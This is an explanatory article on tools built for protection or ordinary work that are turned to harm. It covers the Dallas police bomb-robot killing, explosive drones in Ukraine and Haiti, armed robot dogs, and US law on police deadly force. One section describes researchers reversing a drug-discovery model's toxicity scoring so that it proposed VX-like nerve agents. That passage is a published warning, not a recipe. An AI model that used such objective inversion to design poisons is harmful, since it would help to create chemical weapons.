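# Tools built for safety and turned to harm, and the rules on their intended use

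## The Dallas police robot killing of 2016 and the basic terms

Repurposing a tool means using it in a way its maker did not intend, with or without modifying it. Most repurposing is harmless. It becomes a matter for law and policy when people use a machine built for protection or ordinary work to kill, injure or coerce. Robots and AI systems are easy to repurpose in this way because a machine that can carry a load or search a database for one purpose can usually do so for another. Lawmakers, manufacturers, AI companies and police forces disagree about who, if anyone, should prevent harmful repurposing.

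The standard American example comes from Dallas, Texas. In the early hours of 8 July 2016, police there used a bomb-disposal robot to carry an explosive to a gunman who had killed five officers, then detonated it close to him. This was the first known case of an American police force killing a person with a robot.

### The shooting and the standoff

On the evening of 7 July, about 800 people marched through downtown Dallas to protest the police killings of two Black men, Alton Sterling in Louisiana and Philando Castile in Minnesota. About 100 officers watched over the march, according to the figures in Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush*, an interview ten years later with the officer who negotiated with the gunman. Around 9 p.m., as the march was ending, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran who had served in Afghanistan, parked beside El Centro College and opened fire on the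 police. He killed Lorne Ahrens, Michael Krol, Patricio Zamarripa and Michael Smith of the Dallas police and Brent Thompson of the transit police.

Counts of the wounded differ. Dallas police first reported seven injured officers. On 11 July the police chief, David Brown, raised the number to nine to include two officers from the college, and KERA News (2016) reported two injured civilians as well. *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, gives seven officers. CHDS, a homeland-security studies centre, quotes an FBI figure of nine wounded people, seven of them officers. The FBI probably added the two civilians to the early count of seven officers, so "nine wounded" may refer to different people in different sources.

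Johnson, now bleeding, shot his way into a college building and climbed to the second floor, where he killed Smith by firing through a window. Officers followed the blood and cornered him at the end of a hallway. The fullest account of what followed comes from WFAA, a Dallas television station that fought for years to get the body-camera footage and published its findings in 2021. Johnson fired from behind a corner, and his rounds went through the drywall, so the officers at the other end had little solid cover. Investigators later collected 118 shell casings from that hallway alone, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*.

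Larry Gordon, a negotiator with the department's SWAT (special weapons and tactics) team, talked to Johnson from about 30 feet away. Johnson had asked for a Black negotiator. Gordon is Black, but it took him some time to convince Johnson of that. Gordon offered Johnson a chance to tell his story to television crews. As Gordon remembers it, Johnson answered, "I've said enough with this rifle."

Gordon says the talks lasted four hours, while Brown told CNN that weekend that they lasted "about two hours". Gordon's figure looks more reliable, since he did the talking and WFAA repeated his figure after going through the footage. Brown described Johnson as singing, laughing and playing games with the police, while Gordon described him as "very lucid", but they agreed that he was not going to surrender.

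Johnson also told the police that he had planted bombs. Later searches of downtown Dallas found none, but officers found a large stock of bomb-making materials at his home, which Brown described in CNN's *Dallas Police Chief Holds a News Conference* (2016). Johnson had refused to give Gordon his name, so the officers in the hallway presumably had only his word when deciding how seriously to take a threat from a man who had just shot more than a dozen people.

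### The decision to use the robot

Brown gave his reasons on 10 July, in CNN's *Interview With Dallas Police Chief David Brown* (2016). Johnson was behind a brick corner where nobody could see him, and a sniper could get a shot at him only by exposing officers to grave danger. The talks had made no progress, and Brown believed that Johnson might charge at any second and kill several more officers before they could stop him. On his way to a press conference, Brown told the SWAT team to be creative and to have a plan ready when he got back, and the team came up with a plan to use the robot.

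It had taken them 15 or 20 minutes. In the last part of the 11 July news conference, which continues in CNN's *Dallas Shooting Press Conference; President Visits Dallas* (2016), Brown said he had asked how much explosive they meant to use and had told them not to bring the building down. He said this "was the extent of my guidance". Asked about using a robot at all, he said he would use any tool necessary to save his officers' lives and that "this wasn't an ethical dilemma for me".

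The SWAT officers told WFAA that they had considered other options first. They ruled out a .50-calibre rifle, which Dallas police had used the year before against a man in an armoured van, because it was too dangerous inside a college. They rejected rappelling down the building or breaking in through the ceiling because of the risk to whoever did it, and waiting because Johnson could rush the hallway.

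Some of these reasons are easier to check than others. The footage confirms how exposed the officers were. The claim that Johnson was about to charge was a prediction by experienced people under fire, and nobody can test it now. It is least clear whether anything short of killing him would have worked. When CNN's interviewer asked about riot gas, Brown declined to debate tactics with critics who had not been there. That is understandable days after five officers were killed, but it leaves the question open. Two bystanders, both students, had also hidden in the building all night, afraid to move. Brown said the explosion had not endangered them because the building was so large. He also said he had only recently learned they were there.

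The robot was a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1, made by a subsidiary of the defence company Northrop Grumman. The first police statement, reported in 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016), gave a different model, which the department corrected two days later. Officials reported a charge of about a pound, mainly of the plastic explosive C-4. Brown said the department had bought the robot in 2008 for $151,000. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* says it arrived only in May 2016, through the 1033 program, under which the Pentagon passes equipment to police forces. The discrepancy could matter for policy, because a manufacturer can attach conditions to a robot it sells but has much less control over one that the military passes on.

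A SWAT officer, Jeremy Borchardt, drove the robot down the hall by remote control, watching through its camera. The police had told Johnson that the robot was bringing him a phone. Borchardt saw Johnson crouch and then almost lie down in front of it. Johnson was apparently expecting an assault from behind the robot. When it was near enough, Borchardt tried to set off the explosive charge, but his attempts failed and a colleague set it off instead. The explosion killed Johnson. It also damaged the robot's arm, but the robot still worked.

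### What followed

In Dallas County, a grand jury, a panel of citizens who decide whether to bring criminal charges, examines every police shooting. On 31 January 2018, District Attorney Faith Johnson (no relation to the gunman) announced that the grand jury had returned a "no bill", meaning that none of the officers would face charges (KERA News, *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges*, 2018). A no bill does not include the grand jury's reasoning, so it offers other police forces little guidance on when they might kill a suspect this way. It also does not settle whether the killing met the constitutional standard for police force.

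For a long time, outsiders had little information for judging the decision. The authorities turned down requests from the Associated Press and others for the negotiation transcripts and ballistic reports, citing the open investigation. Brown wrote about the night in his autobiography, but said he had deliberately not looked at the investigative file. Until WFAA obtained the footage, the public account rested largely on what Brown had said in the first few days.

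There is little sign that anyone had prepared for such a use. MuckRock asked the department for all its training materials on the robot and got twelve pages. The only training document among them was a seven-slide presentation from 2003, which did not mention using the robot as a weapon. This is weak evidence of what officers knew, because the presentation is older than the robot and we can learn little from it about later training. A source at the federal firearms and explosives agency also told ABC News that police had practised the method but never used it. Still, the lack of relevant training material fits Brown's description of an idea that his officers improvised on the spot.

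Many people expected other police departments to copy Dallas. Pete Blair, who ran a police training centre at Texas State University, said in Halcli and Frazee's *Robot-delivered lethal explosive in Dallas police standoff was a first, experts say* (2016) that once someone sets an example, others tend to follow it. Seven years later, other departments mostly had not copied Dallas. The Dallas Observer, in *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* (2023), attributed this to the price of the robots and to how rarely blowing one up is the obvious choice. The Dallas police told the newspaper that they were keeping the option.

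### Why a bomb-disposal robot could do this

Bomb-disposal robots exist so that nobody has to walk up to a bomb. Army Technology's *Lobster bomb disposal* describes the job as disabling a charge or detonating it safely while the operator stays at a distance. Robots have done this since a British machine called the Wheelbarrow in 1972. The operator drives the robot up to the suspicious object and inspects it by camera. If the object has to be dealt with where it lies, one method is to use a disrupter, which the robot maker Boston Dynamics describes as a way to open a suspected item remotely or render it safe, in some versions with water. Another is to place an explosive charge next to the object and blow it up.

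Placing explosives was already part of a bomb disposal robot's work. Popular Science's *Police Used Bomb Disposal Robot To Kill A Dallas Shooting Suspect* notes that these robots often carry charges to detonate other bombs. According to *Engineers Deliver Robot to Neutralize Remote Explosives* (2005), US Air Force engineers built the BomBot, a model cheap enough for the military to lose, to put a charge on or near a roadside bomb.

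The arm of the Mark V-A1 can lift between 60 and 145 pounds, depending on how far it is reaching. The robot can carry a charge down a corridor and leave it beside a man in the same way it would leave it beside a backpack. In ordinary bomb disposal, officers prevent harm by moving people away before the blast. This precaution is part of the bomb squad's procedure, and the robot has no mechanism to enforce it. In Dallas the officers used the same camera and arm, but the person near the charge was the target. Someone whom The Intercept (2016) interviewed the day after thought that dealing remotely with an armed person "would not be that much different" from dealing with a bomb, except that bombs don't move.

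Johnson could have moved, which is where the story about the phone comes in. Police robots really do carry phones to people in standoffs. In San Jose in 2015 one brought a phone and a pizza to a man threatening suicide on an overpass, as Weisberger recounts in *'Bomb Robot' Kills Dallas Shooter*. The ruse in Dallas was believable because of such errands, and it may have helped the robot get close. It may also have a cost, if the next man in a barricaded room has heard of Dallas and won't let the robot with the phone anywhere near him. (There is no evidence that this has happened.)

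The Dallas killing was a large escalation, but police had also used such robots against people before, without killing them. Officers in Ohio used one to spray a robbery suspect with tear gas in 2014. In Tennessee in 2011, a robot fired tear-gas canisters at a suspect's mobile home, which then burned to the ground, though the suspect escaped unharmed.

### Terms, and three kinds of repurposing

The Dallas machine was a teleoperated robot, which means a person steered it from a distance and it did not choose its own actions. Headlines about a "killer robot" obscured this. Brown approved the plan, Borchardt drove the robot, and officers set off the explosive. Blair told Halcli and Frazee that "a robot is not an autonomous unit" and compared the case to that of a police sniper, in which the officer is responsible for the shot and the commander for the order. There is a real dispute over whether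 killing from a safe distance changes when police may kill, but it concerns how people use a machine.

A tool's intended use is the use for which its maker designs, describes and supplies it. The intended use of the Andros seems easy to state, and it does not include killing suspects. Intended use is harder to state for a general-purpose system, meaning a robot or AI model built to do many tasks, because its user largely decides what it is for. Bomb robots have become more general-purpose. In the US government's equipment list for emergency responders, a single entry for robots, FEMA's *03OE-07-ROBT*, covers explosives, hazardous materials, search and rescue, surveillance and "tactical law enforcement operations". If a maker sells a robot for something as broad as tactical police work, a police force could argue that the Dallas killing was an extreme case of the intended use rather than a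 repurposing.

It also helps to separate three ways of repurposing a tool, because they leave different openings for anyone who wants to prevent it.

- **The same tool with a new target.** The machine does what it has always done, to something or someone else. A maker can hardly remove the dangerous ability without removing the useful one.
- **A tool with an added weapon.** Somebody fits a weapon to a machine that came without one. The strategist Peter Singer has described a military case, which Popular Science reports, of a surveillance robot that killed an insurgent with a Claymore mine. Here there is a physical change that a maker could forbid or a legislature could define.
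- **Software given a new objective.** A program that searches for good answers to one question gets a different question, or the same one with the scoring reversed. The hardware stays as it was, and an outsider may see nothing at all.

The Dallas case falls somewhere between a new target and an added weapon. Such robots normally carried explosive charges, but officers assembled this one specifically to kill a man. People who stress the robot's ordinary function tend to see another way to deliver force that the police could already use, while those who stress the explosive tend to see a new weapon.

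There are six main views on how to govern such uses, and some of them are compatible:

- Existing law on police force is enough, because it already governs when officers may kill, whatever they kill with.
- Legislatures should ban armed police robots by statute.
- The makers of robots and AI models should restrict what customers do with them, through sale terms, licences and usage policies.
- A government customer should be free to make any lawful use of what it buys, without the supplier's permission.
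- Suppliers should answer for misuse that they could reasonably have foreseen.
- Engineers should build the limits into the tool itself, so that it cannot easily do the harmful thing.

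## Other tools turned to harm: drones, robot dogs and a drug-discovery model

The Dallas officers improvised a weapon for a single standoff. Soldiers, contractors and police officers now routinely do the same with small drones, fixing explosives to them and steering them to people. Armies have also put guns on four-legged robots, and a small drug company has shown that a program for finding medicines can be used to design poisons. Drones have killed more than a thousand people in Haiti alone, while the drug program has harmed no one.

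### Small drones in war

People buy consumer drones to take photographs, inspect roofs or race, but attaching an explosive turns one into a weapon. The drone can drop a grenade and fly back, or fly into the target and explode. Islamic State fighters were already dropping grenades from shop-bought quadcopters during the battle for Mosul, Iraq, in 2016 and 2017.

The war in Ukraine has taken this much further. Both armies fly FPV ("first person view") drones, whose pilots watch the camera feed in a closed headset until the drone explodes. Ukrainian and Russian soldiers detonate thousands of them every month, and each usually kills one person, according to Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026). These are a reporter's round figures, not a count, but nobody seriously disputes that small drones now kill people in Ukraine on a large scale.

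"Repurposing" describes the early use of consumer drones as weapons better than it describes current use. A fighter who straps a grenade to a camera drone is repurposing it. But when an army orders thousands of drones meant to explode, they are weapons by intended use, even if their frames and motors would suit a hobbyist equally well.

### Explosive drones in Haitian policing

Haiti's government uses explosive drones in what is formally police work. Gangs control large parts of the capital, Port-au-Prince, and a unit created by Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, known as the Task Force, has been attacking them from the air since 1 March 2025. Its members are Haitian police officers and foreign contractors from Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince, the former US Navy SEAL who founded the private security firm Blackwater. Coto (2025) reported for the Associated Press on a plan to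 send nearly 200 people under a one-year deal, and Il Post still put the number of contractors at almost 200 in December 2026. Haiti's national police do not oversee the Task Force, according to an Associated Press story in The Republic.

Reuters (2026) describes the aircraft as quadcopters with explosives strapped to them, so this is a case of a tool with an added weapon. JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* reports that the US ambassador to Haiti confirmed the government had signed a contract with Vectus to supply the quadcopters. The US State Department gave the company a licence to export defence services. It is unclear whether the quadcopters began as consumer models, but their supplier also helps to run the operations. In Dallas, by contrast, the police had the idea, and the robot's maker played no known part in it.

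The drones did not have to be used this way. The spokesman for the Gang Suppression Force, a UN-authorised international mission in Haiti, told Il Post that the force flies drones only for reconnaissance.

The fullest count of deaths comes from Human Rights Watch and is reported in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026). Drone strikes killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738 in 141 operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly belonged to no criminal group.

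United Nations figures suggest a similar total. The UN attributed at least 547 deaths to drone operations up to 20 September 2025. The *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026), from BINUH, the UN's office in the country, records 917 people killed in security operations against gangs from October to December, 498 of them in ground operations. That leaves about 419 killed by drones or by gunfire from helicopters, which the contractors also use. The two figures add up to roughly 970 deaths before the new year, not counting the last ten days of September. The strikes were becoming more frequent, so 1,243 by late January is plausible.

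The UN human rights office found that drone and helicopter operations had killed 60 people with no gang ties and injured 49 by mid-January 2026. Human Rights Watch's figures for drones alone add up to the same totals, although it lists 17 children among the dead and the UN lists 13. The two organisations may have worked from overlapping records, which would make the match weaker evidence that the totals are accurate.

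Human Rights Watch's count stops in January, and the strikes did not. For the months since then, the clearest UN figures cover bystanders only. Drones killed or injured 69 of them between January and March 2026. BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) gives nine for April to June, six of them children. For July to September, Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report, gives four killed, including two children, and ten injured. (Small Wars Journal attributes all 69 of the earlier victims to one strike on a gang leader's home and counts them all as dead. This looks like a misreading of the UN's total for the quarter, which includes the wounded.)

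The drop after March could reflect fewer strikes, more careful strikes, or worse access for the people counting. Il Post reports that the campaign has slowed recently because gangs have left some of the central districts that the drones hit most often. El Salvador sent troops to Haiti at the end of October 2026, and they also fly explosive drones.

The number of strikes is much less certain. *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs*, a CNN investigation (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026), reports more than 2,000 since March 2025 but gives no source for the figure. It may be compatible with 141 operations by January, since one operation can involve several drones. Il Post divides the 1,243 deaths by about 140 strikes, gets nearly nine deaths per drone, and compares that with the usual single death in Ukraine. Haiti's crowded neighbourhoods probably make each explosion deadlier,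 but nine deaths per drone is too high an estimate if operations often use more than one drone.

On these figures, about 5 per cent of the people the drones killed were bystanders. Between October and December 2025, bystanders made up 147 of the 789 people killed or injured in police ground operations (19 per cent), compared with 32 of about 590 in drone and helicopter operations (5 per cent). Someone defending the drones could fairly cite this difference.

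But the comparison depends on knowing who belonged to a gang, which is hard to establish from outside a neighbourhood that a gang controls. BINUH warns that its limited capacity in the field keeps it from determining the ages of young people killed in security operations, so it may be undercounting children with gang ties. UNICEF estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of gang members are minors, and gangs recruit many of them by force. A 14-year-old forced to join a gang would not be counted as a bystander. Gang members and relatives of victims told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians. The gang members have an obvious reason to say so, but the relatives' accounts are harder to dismiss.

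Sources disagree on the date and death toll of even a well-known strike. On 20 September 2025, two drones hit a birthday celebration for a gang leader, Steevenson Albert, in the Simon Pelé area. *Kamikaze Drone Operations* (2025), by the Haitian human rights group RNDDH, draws on interviews with victims, relatives and residents and reports children among the casualties. Small Wars Journal cites a toll of 13 dead, including three children, from Doctors Without Borders. It also quotes a research group, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, which puts the toll at 15 civilians, including eight children, and dates the strike to 23 September. The UN human rights office reports that four children died while playing in a street near the party.

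Prince defends the campaign in military terms, telling Paton Walsh and Hu that "wars are won by taking significant numbers of enemy manpower off the battlefield". He also said that the police had been losing a truck a week to ambushes before the Task Force arrived, and that this had stopped. Many Haitians have good reason to want something done. Global Issues reported that gangs killed at least 105 people in two attacks on the town of Kenscoff in July and August 2026, including more than 36 who were shot in a church courtyard.

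There is some evidence of progress. The UN said in September 2026 that security operations had helped stop the gangs' expansion in the capital and clear some areas, including downtown. The Miami Herald described a bulldozer clearing burnt-out vehicles from one of the city's main streets, which then briefly opened to traffic. A clergyman who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones had helped the police take a strategic position near Kenscoff.

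Other results are less encouraging. Prince had aimed to free the country's key roads within a year, but eighteen months later gang checkpoints still blocked the route from the capital to Cap-Haïtien in the north. By March 2026, according to the Global Initiative, the campaign had not killed or captured any major gang leader. The leaders had reportedly dug shelters, fortified buildings and surrounded themselves with civilians. Gang members whom security forces had driven out of two neighbourhoods earlier in 2026 were gradually returning by the autumn. Police units, helicopters, vigilante groups and the international force have also been fighting the gangs, so it is difficult to say how much of any gain or failure is due to the drones.

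The drone operations in Haiti have had little oversight. In its report on late 2025, BINUH said it had no information that the authorities had opened any investigation into the resulting deaths and injuries. In *Haiti*, Amnesty International asks the government to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called the lethal force against gangs unnecessary, disproportionate and probably unlawful under international law. In Dallas, by contrast, a grand jury examined the one death the robot caused.

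### Robot dogs with rifles

Four-legged robots can climb stairs and cross rubble that would stop a machine on wheels, so they suit inspection, scouting and carrying loads. For years, the US military has experimented with them for reconnaissance and support. On 25 May 2024, Chinese state television showed a video from military drills with Cambodia in which a dog-like robot of about 110 pounds carried and fired an automatic rifle. A Chinese military spokesman said such robots could become "a new member in our urban combat operations".

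The video is good evidence that the robot could fire a rifle but weak evidence of anything more, because an army filming its own exercise chooses what to show. The spokesman said the robot could do many tasks autonomously, but walking to a spot without help is very different from choosing whom to shoot. It is unclear from the public description whether a soldier aimed and fired the rifle remotely. Nobody is known to have been hurt.

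The Chinese military was using the robots, but Shane (2024), in *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress*, does not name their manufacturer. The footage alone does not show whether the army added a gun to a commercial robot or a defence contractor built the robot to carry a rifle. The first would be a clear case of a tool with an added weapon, and directly relevant to the pledge that several robot makers have signed against arming their products. If a contractor built the robot to carry a rifle, nobody repurposed anything and the pledge is irrelevant.

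A clearer American example of a robot from the open market is in an October 2023 Military Times story, which Shane links to, about US Marines firing a rocket from a robot "goat" that was available on Amazon. Congress still treated armed robot dogs as a Chinese threat. In June 2024 the House of Representatives added a demand to its annual defence bill, with no member objecting, that the Pentagon assess the danger from "rifle-toting robot dogs used by China".

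### A drug-discovery model that looked for poisons

In 2020, the organisers of a conference in Switzerland on chemical and biological threats invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a talk on how someone could misuse drug-discovery software. The small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to try this with their own program, MegaSyn, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

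Like many drug-discovery systems, MegaSyn proposes molecules and scores them on criteria that its users choose. For example, a molecule might score higher if a neural network predicts that it will act strongly on a particular protein. The company normally also used data on toxicity in animals to steer the search away from molecules with dangerous side effects.

For the exercise, the researchers set the program to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it, and asked for molecules similar to the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 candidates, including VX itself, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules. The program predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX.

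Little changed except the software's objective. The company had already used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same molecular target as VX and might treat conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, so the dangerous search was close to the company's usual work. Urbina told Scientific American that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues published the exercise as a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 and briefed the White House science office on it. They deliberately left the work unfinished, without using computers to narrow down the list or testing any of the substances. The predictions had made Urbina and Ekins uncomfortable, and they wondered whether running the program at all had crossed an ethical line. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop once they had shown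 that the threat could be real.

Stopping there also limits what the exercise can prove, because a prediction of toxicity is a model's estimate and can be wrong. Even if it is right, somebody would still have to find a way to make the molecule and turn it into a working weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had shown "time and again" that what looks possible in theory may fail in practice. The known nerve agents on the list suggest that the program's scores reflect real toxicity, but those substances were already public. The new molecules are more worrying, but there is less evidence that they are toxic.

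Elana Fertig, of Johns Hopkins University, took the danger more seriously. She argued that even if the later steps are hard, a tool that quickly generates a vast number of hazardous candidates could speed up the work of someone who can manage the rest. Her argument is largely compatible with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's, since a long list of candidates could save time for a state laboratory able to make them but would be of little use to an amateur who cannot. There is more disagreement over what to do now. The researchers proposed, among other things, checking people's credentials before giving them access to such models. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought such regulation could be premature until someone shows that the technology makes weapons easier to develop.

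The researchers did not want people to conclude that drug-discovery AI is bad. Ekins said these tools "actually do have a lot of value" and that the exercise was a note of caution.

### Skill, cost and modification

| Case | Change to the tool | Skill needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas bomb robot | Explosive charge for use against a person | Driving the robot, handling explosives | $151,000 for the robot, by the police chief's account |
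| Small drones in Ukraine | Explosive charge | Piloting by headset, handling explosives | Low enough for armies to use up thousands a month |
| Drones in Haiti | Explosive charge | The same, plus finding and following targets | Price per drone unclear; nearly 200 foreign staff |
| Robot dog with a rifle | Gun and a way to fire it | Keeping a walking machine steady enough to shoot | Unclear |
| MegaSyn | New scoring goal, no new hardware | Programming and knowledge of drug design | A 2015 Mac and under six hours of computing |

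MegaSyn needed the smallest change and did the least harm. Attaching the charge to a drone nearly completes the weapon, leaving only the flight. Changing MegaSyn's goal produced a list of molecules, but the hardest work would still have remained. The ease of modifying a tool is therefore a poor measure of its danger unless we also consider how much work is left afterwards.

The exercise required more than a Mac and six hours of running MegaSyn. The company had already built the software, and the people running it were specialists who had used it for years. An outsider would have needed comparable software and enough knowledge of chemistry to interpret the results. That barrier gets lower as such programs become easier to obtain and use, but the difficulty of making a nerve agent has little to do with software.

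The hardest skill in using the drones seems to be handling the explosives safely. Two Haitian police officers died in August 2025 when an explosive drone went off by accident at a SWAT base. Three of the Salvadoran soldiers who arrived in October 2026 died while handling one of their own explosive drones. Both groups had training and an organisation behind them, so a lone amateur would presumably run an even greater risk.

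Price also affects how often people use a weapon, as the Dallas Observer suggested about police robots. An FPV drone destroys itself on every successful mission, so the tactic makes sense only if the drones are cheap, and cheap drones let a force strike again the next day. Haiti's government also pays contractors to choose targets and fly missions, which a small gang would find harder to match than the hardware. Gangs may still be trying to get drones. Haitian prosecutors have been investigating an alleged purchase by gang members in the Dominican Republic, though by spring 2026 they had released 23 of the 36 people implicated.

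Apart from the Islamic State fighters, the people who armed these machines worked for governments or under contract to them: the Dallas police, the armies in Ukraine, Haiti's Task Force, the Chinese military and the US Marines. Measures that keep dangerous tools away from criminals would not have stopped these groups. Anyone who examines one of the machines can see a rifle on a robot's back or a charge under a drone. MegaSyn, however, ran on an ordinary computer, and an outsider would have had to look at its scoring goal or its results to know that it was no longer searching for medicines.

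## The view that existing law on police force is enough

American police may kill only in limited circumstances, whatever weapon they use. After the Dallas killing, several legal scholars and policing experts argued that these limits already covered it. In their view, whether the killing was lawful depended on whether the police had sufficient reason to kill Micah Johnson, not on whether they used a robot or a rifle.

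### Why the weapon might make no difference

The law professor Michael Dorf made the argument most fully a week after the shooting, in Verdict's *What’s the Matter With “Bomb Robots”?* He wrote that if it would have been reasonable to shoot Johnson, it was reasonable to kill him with a bomb robot. Dorf compared the machine to a heavy remote-control car and noted that killing with it takes two human acts, sending it in and setting off the charge, while shooting someone takes only one. He shared the general unease about police use of military equipment but did not think Dallas was a good example of the problem. The explosion killed only its target, and the police seemed to have chosen it to protect officers, not because they were eager to use a high-tech toy.

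Ryan Calo, who studies robotics law at the University of Washington, agreed, saying that "no court would find a legal problem here" (quoted by the former prosecutor Val Van Brocklin in Police1's *Defusing police use of ‘bomb robots’*). He thought people were uneasy because they expect police to kill with firearms, and would have felt the same if officers had dropped an anvil on the gunman (Roberts, 2016, *Why It’s Legal for Police to Kill With a Robot*). The criminologist David Klinger said that police who need deadly force have always used whatever was available, including their cars (Jacobo, 2016, *Robot Bomb Used to Kill Dallas Suspect Appears to Be First Time*). Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which often opposes the police in court, also said that the choice of weapon "does not change the constitutional calculus".

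The best reason to hold this view is that a rule about weapons may protect nobody if the police are allowed to kill anyway. If Texas had banned armed robots but allowed snipers, the police could still have killed Johnson, and an officer might have died trying to get a clear shot. A rule about when force is justified also applies to new machines before any legislature has heard of them.

Calo and Stanley did not say that new rules are unnecessary. Calo saw a problem with using lethally armed drones or ground robots in routine stops, because officers would be less aware of what was going on and could escalate more easily. Stanley warned that police might overuse robots, and wanted them to keep remote force for extraordinary situations. A person can consistently think that the robot made no constitutional difference in Dallas and still want rules on when police may arm one.

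### The constitutional test and the Dallas facts

State statutes set out when police may use deadly force, and federal courts set a minimum standard by applying the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. There is no federal statute on when police may use deadly force.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). In October 1974 a Memphis police officer, Elton Hymon, followed a suspected burglar to a back-yard fence. Hymon was "reasonably sure" that the suspect had no weapon, but shot him in the back of the head as he climbed, to stop him from escaping. The suspect, Edward Garner, was 15 and had taken ten dollars and a purse. Tennessee law allowed officers to use "all the necessary means" to arrest someone who fled.

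The Court held, by six votes to three, that the state could not authorise such a killing. Killing a suspect to stop him counts as seizing him, so it must be reasonable. Officers may use deadly force only if they have probable cause, meaning good factual grounds, to believe that the suspect threatens death or serious injury to them or others. They should also give a warning where feasible.

Killing Johnson was plainly a seizure. The Court has since described a seizure as ending someone's freedom of movement "through means intentionally applied", which covers a bomb as well as a bullet. (It probably does not cover accidents. If the blast had injured the two students hiding in the building, they would have struggled to bring a Fourth Amendment claim, because the officers were not trying to stop them.)

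The threat was also much stronger than in Memphis. Johnson still had his rifle and had been firing at the officers in the hallway. Dorf noted that *Garner* does not fit Dallas perfectly, since Johnson was trapped and Garner was escaping. The police would therefore have to rely on the danger Johnson posed while cornered rather than the risk of his escape.

The warning requirement is a bigger problem for the police. The mayor of Dallas, Mike Rawlings, told reporters that Johnson could have come out unharmed and chose to stay in, which suggests that Johnson knew the police would eventually use force. But the police told him that the robot was bringing a phone. They could argue that a warning about the explosive was not feasible because it would have ruined the plan. A court would probably accept this for a gunman as dangerous as Johnson, although by the same argument the police would never have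 to give a warning before a surprise attack.

In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court made objective reasonableness the test for all use of force by police. The case concerned a diabetic man whom officers injured after he hurried out of a shop. Judges and juries must consider what a reasonable officer could have done at the scene, without the benefit of hindsight. They look in particular at how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or trying to flee. FLETC's *Part II*, a training text for federal police, compares these factors to a checklist of possible justifications and adds that the list is incomplete. Officers' private motives do not count, so it would make no legal difference if some of the Dallas officers had wanted revenge for their colleagues.

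All three factors favour the police in Dallas, but the threat matters most. The Ninth Circuit's *9.27 Particular Rights—Fourth Amendment—Unreasonable Seizure of Person—Excessive Force*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, cites a ruling that past violence cannot justify significant force against someone who is no longer an immediate threat. The five murders alone therefore did not justify the force used against Johnson. The justification depends largely on the police chief's belief that Johnson might charge at any second.

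Under the instruction, jurors must also consider how long the officers had to decide. Courts give police some latitude because officers often have to make split-second judgments. In Dallas, however, the police had hours to talk and time to plan, so their claim to that latitude is weaker. A court today would have to consider the whole standoff, not only its last moments, because the Supreme Court rejected the narrower approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025).

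In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court explained how to weigh one life against others. Victor Harris fled from police in Georgia at more than 85 miles per hour. After six minutes, a deputy, Timothy Scott, rammed his car, and the crash left Harris quadriplegic. Harris argued that ramming was deadly force and that Scott had not met the conditions in *Garner*. Eight of the nine justices disagreed, writing that *Garner* had not created "a magical on/off switch" that triggers fixed conditions whenever police use deadly force. Courts must instead compare the risk to the suspect with the risk to everyone else, considering how many lives are in danger and who is to blame.

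Johnson had created the danger, and the officers in the hallway were innocent, so this comparison also favours the police. But two differences weaken it. The majority in *Scott* stressed that ramming a car is not nearly certain to kill, as a shot to the back of the head is. A pound of explosive set off beside a man on the floor carries that near certainty, or comes very close to it. The justices also refused to make police abandon a chase, partly because every reckless driver would then know how to escape, but waiting for Johnson would not have meant letting him go.

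The law does not generally require police to choose the least harmful option. The Ninth Circuit, quoting its earlier cases, says that officers facing a threat "need not avail themselves of the least intrusive means". Van Brocklin writes that the Fourth Amendment does not require them to try every other reasonable option before they kill. Alternatives still count as one factor among many. A lawyer for Johnson's family could have asked why the police did not use tear gas and whether they could have held out longer, but the family could not have won merely by showing that a gentler plan existed. David Jaros, a law professor whom Police1 quotes, expected future cases to depend on "the danger in waiting a little longer".

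A court would probably have found the killing lawful. The doubts are about whether force was urgently needed, why police gave no warning, and why they didn't try alternatives. Most of these doubts would also apply if a sniper had fired.

The weapon is still relevant, though. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Garner* that reasonableness depends on how the police carry out a seizure as well as when. As one example, it cited a case in which it had refused to let the state operate on a suspect under general anaesthetic to obtain evidence. No special rule exists for robots, but a weapon can change the likelihood of death, the risk to bystanders and whether a warning is possible, all of which affect whether the force is reasonable. Dorf's comparison with shooting holds for Dallas because the explosion happened away from other people. It would not hold in a crowded block of flats, where a bomb might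 be unreasonable even if a single aimed shot was not.

### Prosecution, lawsuits and immunity

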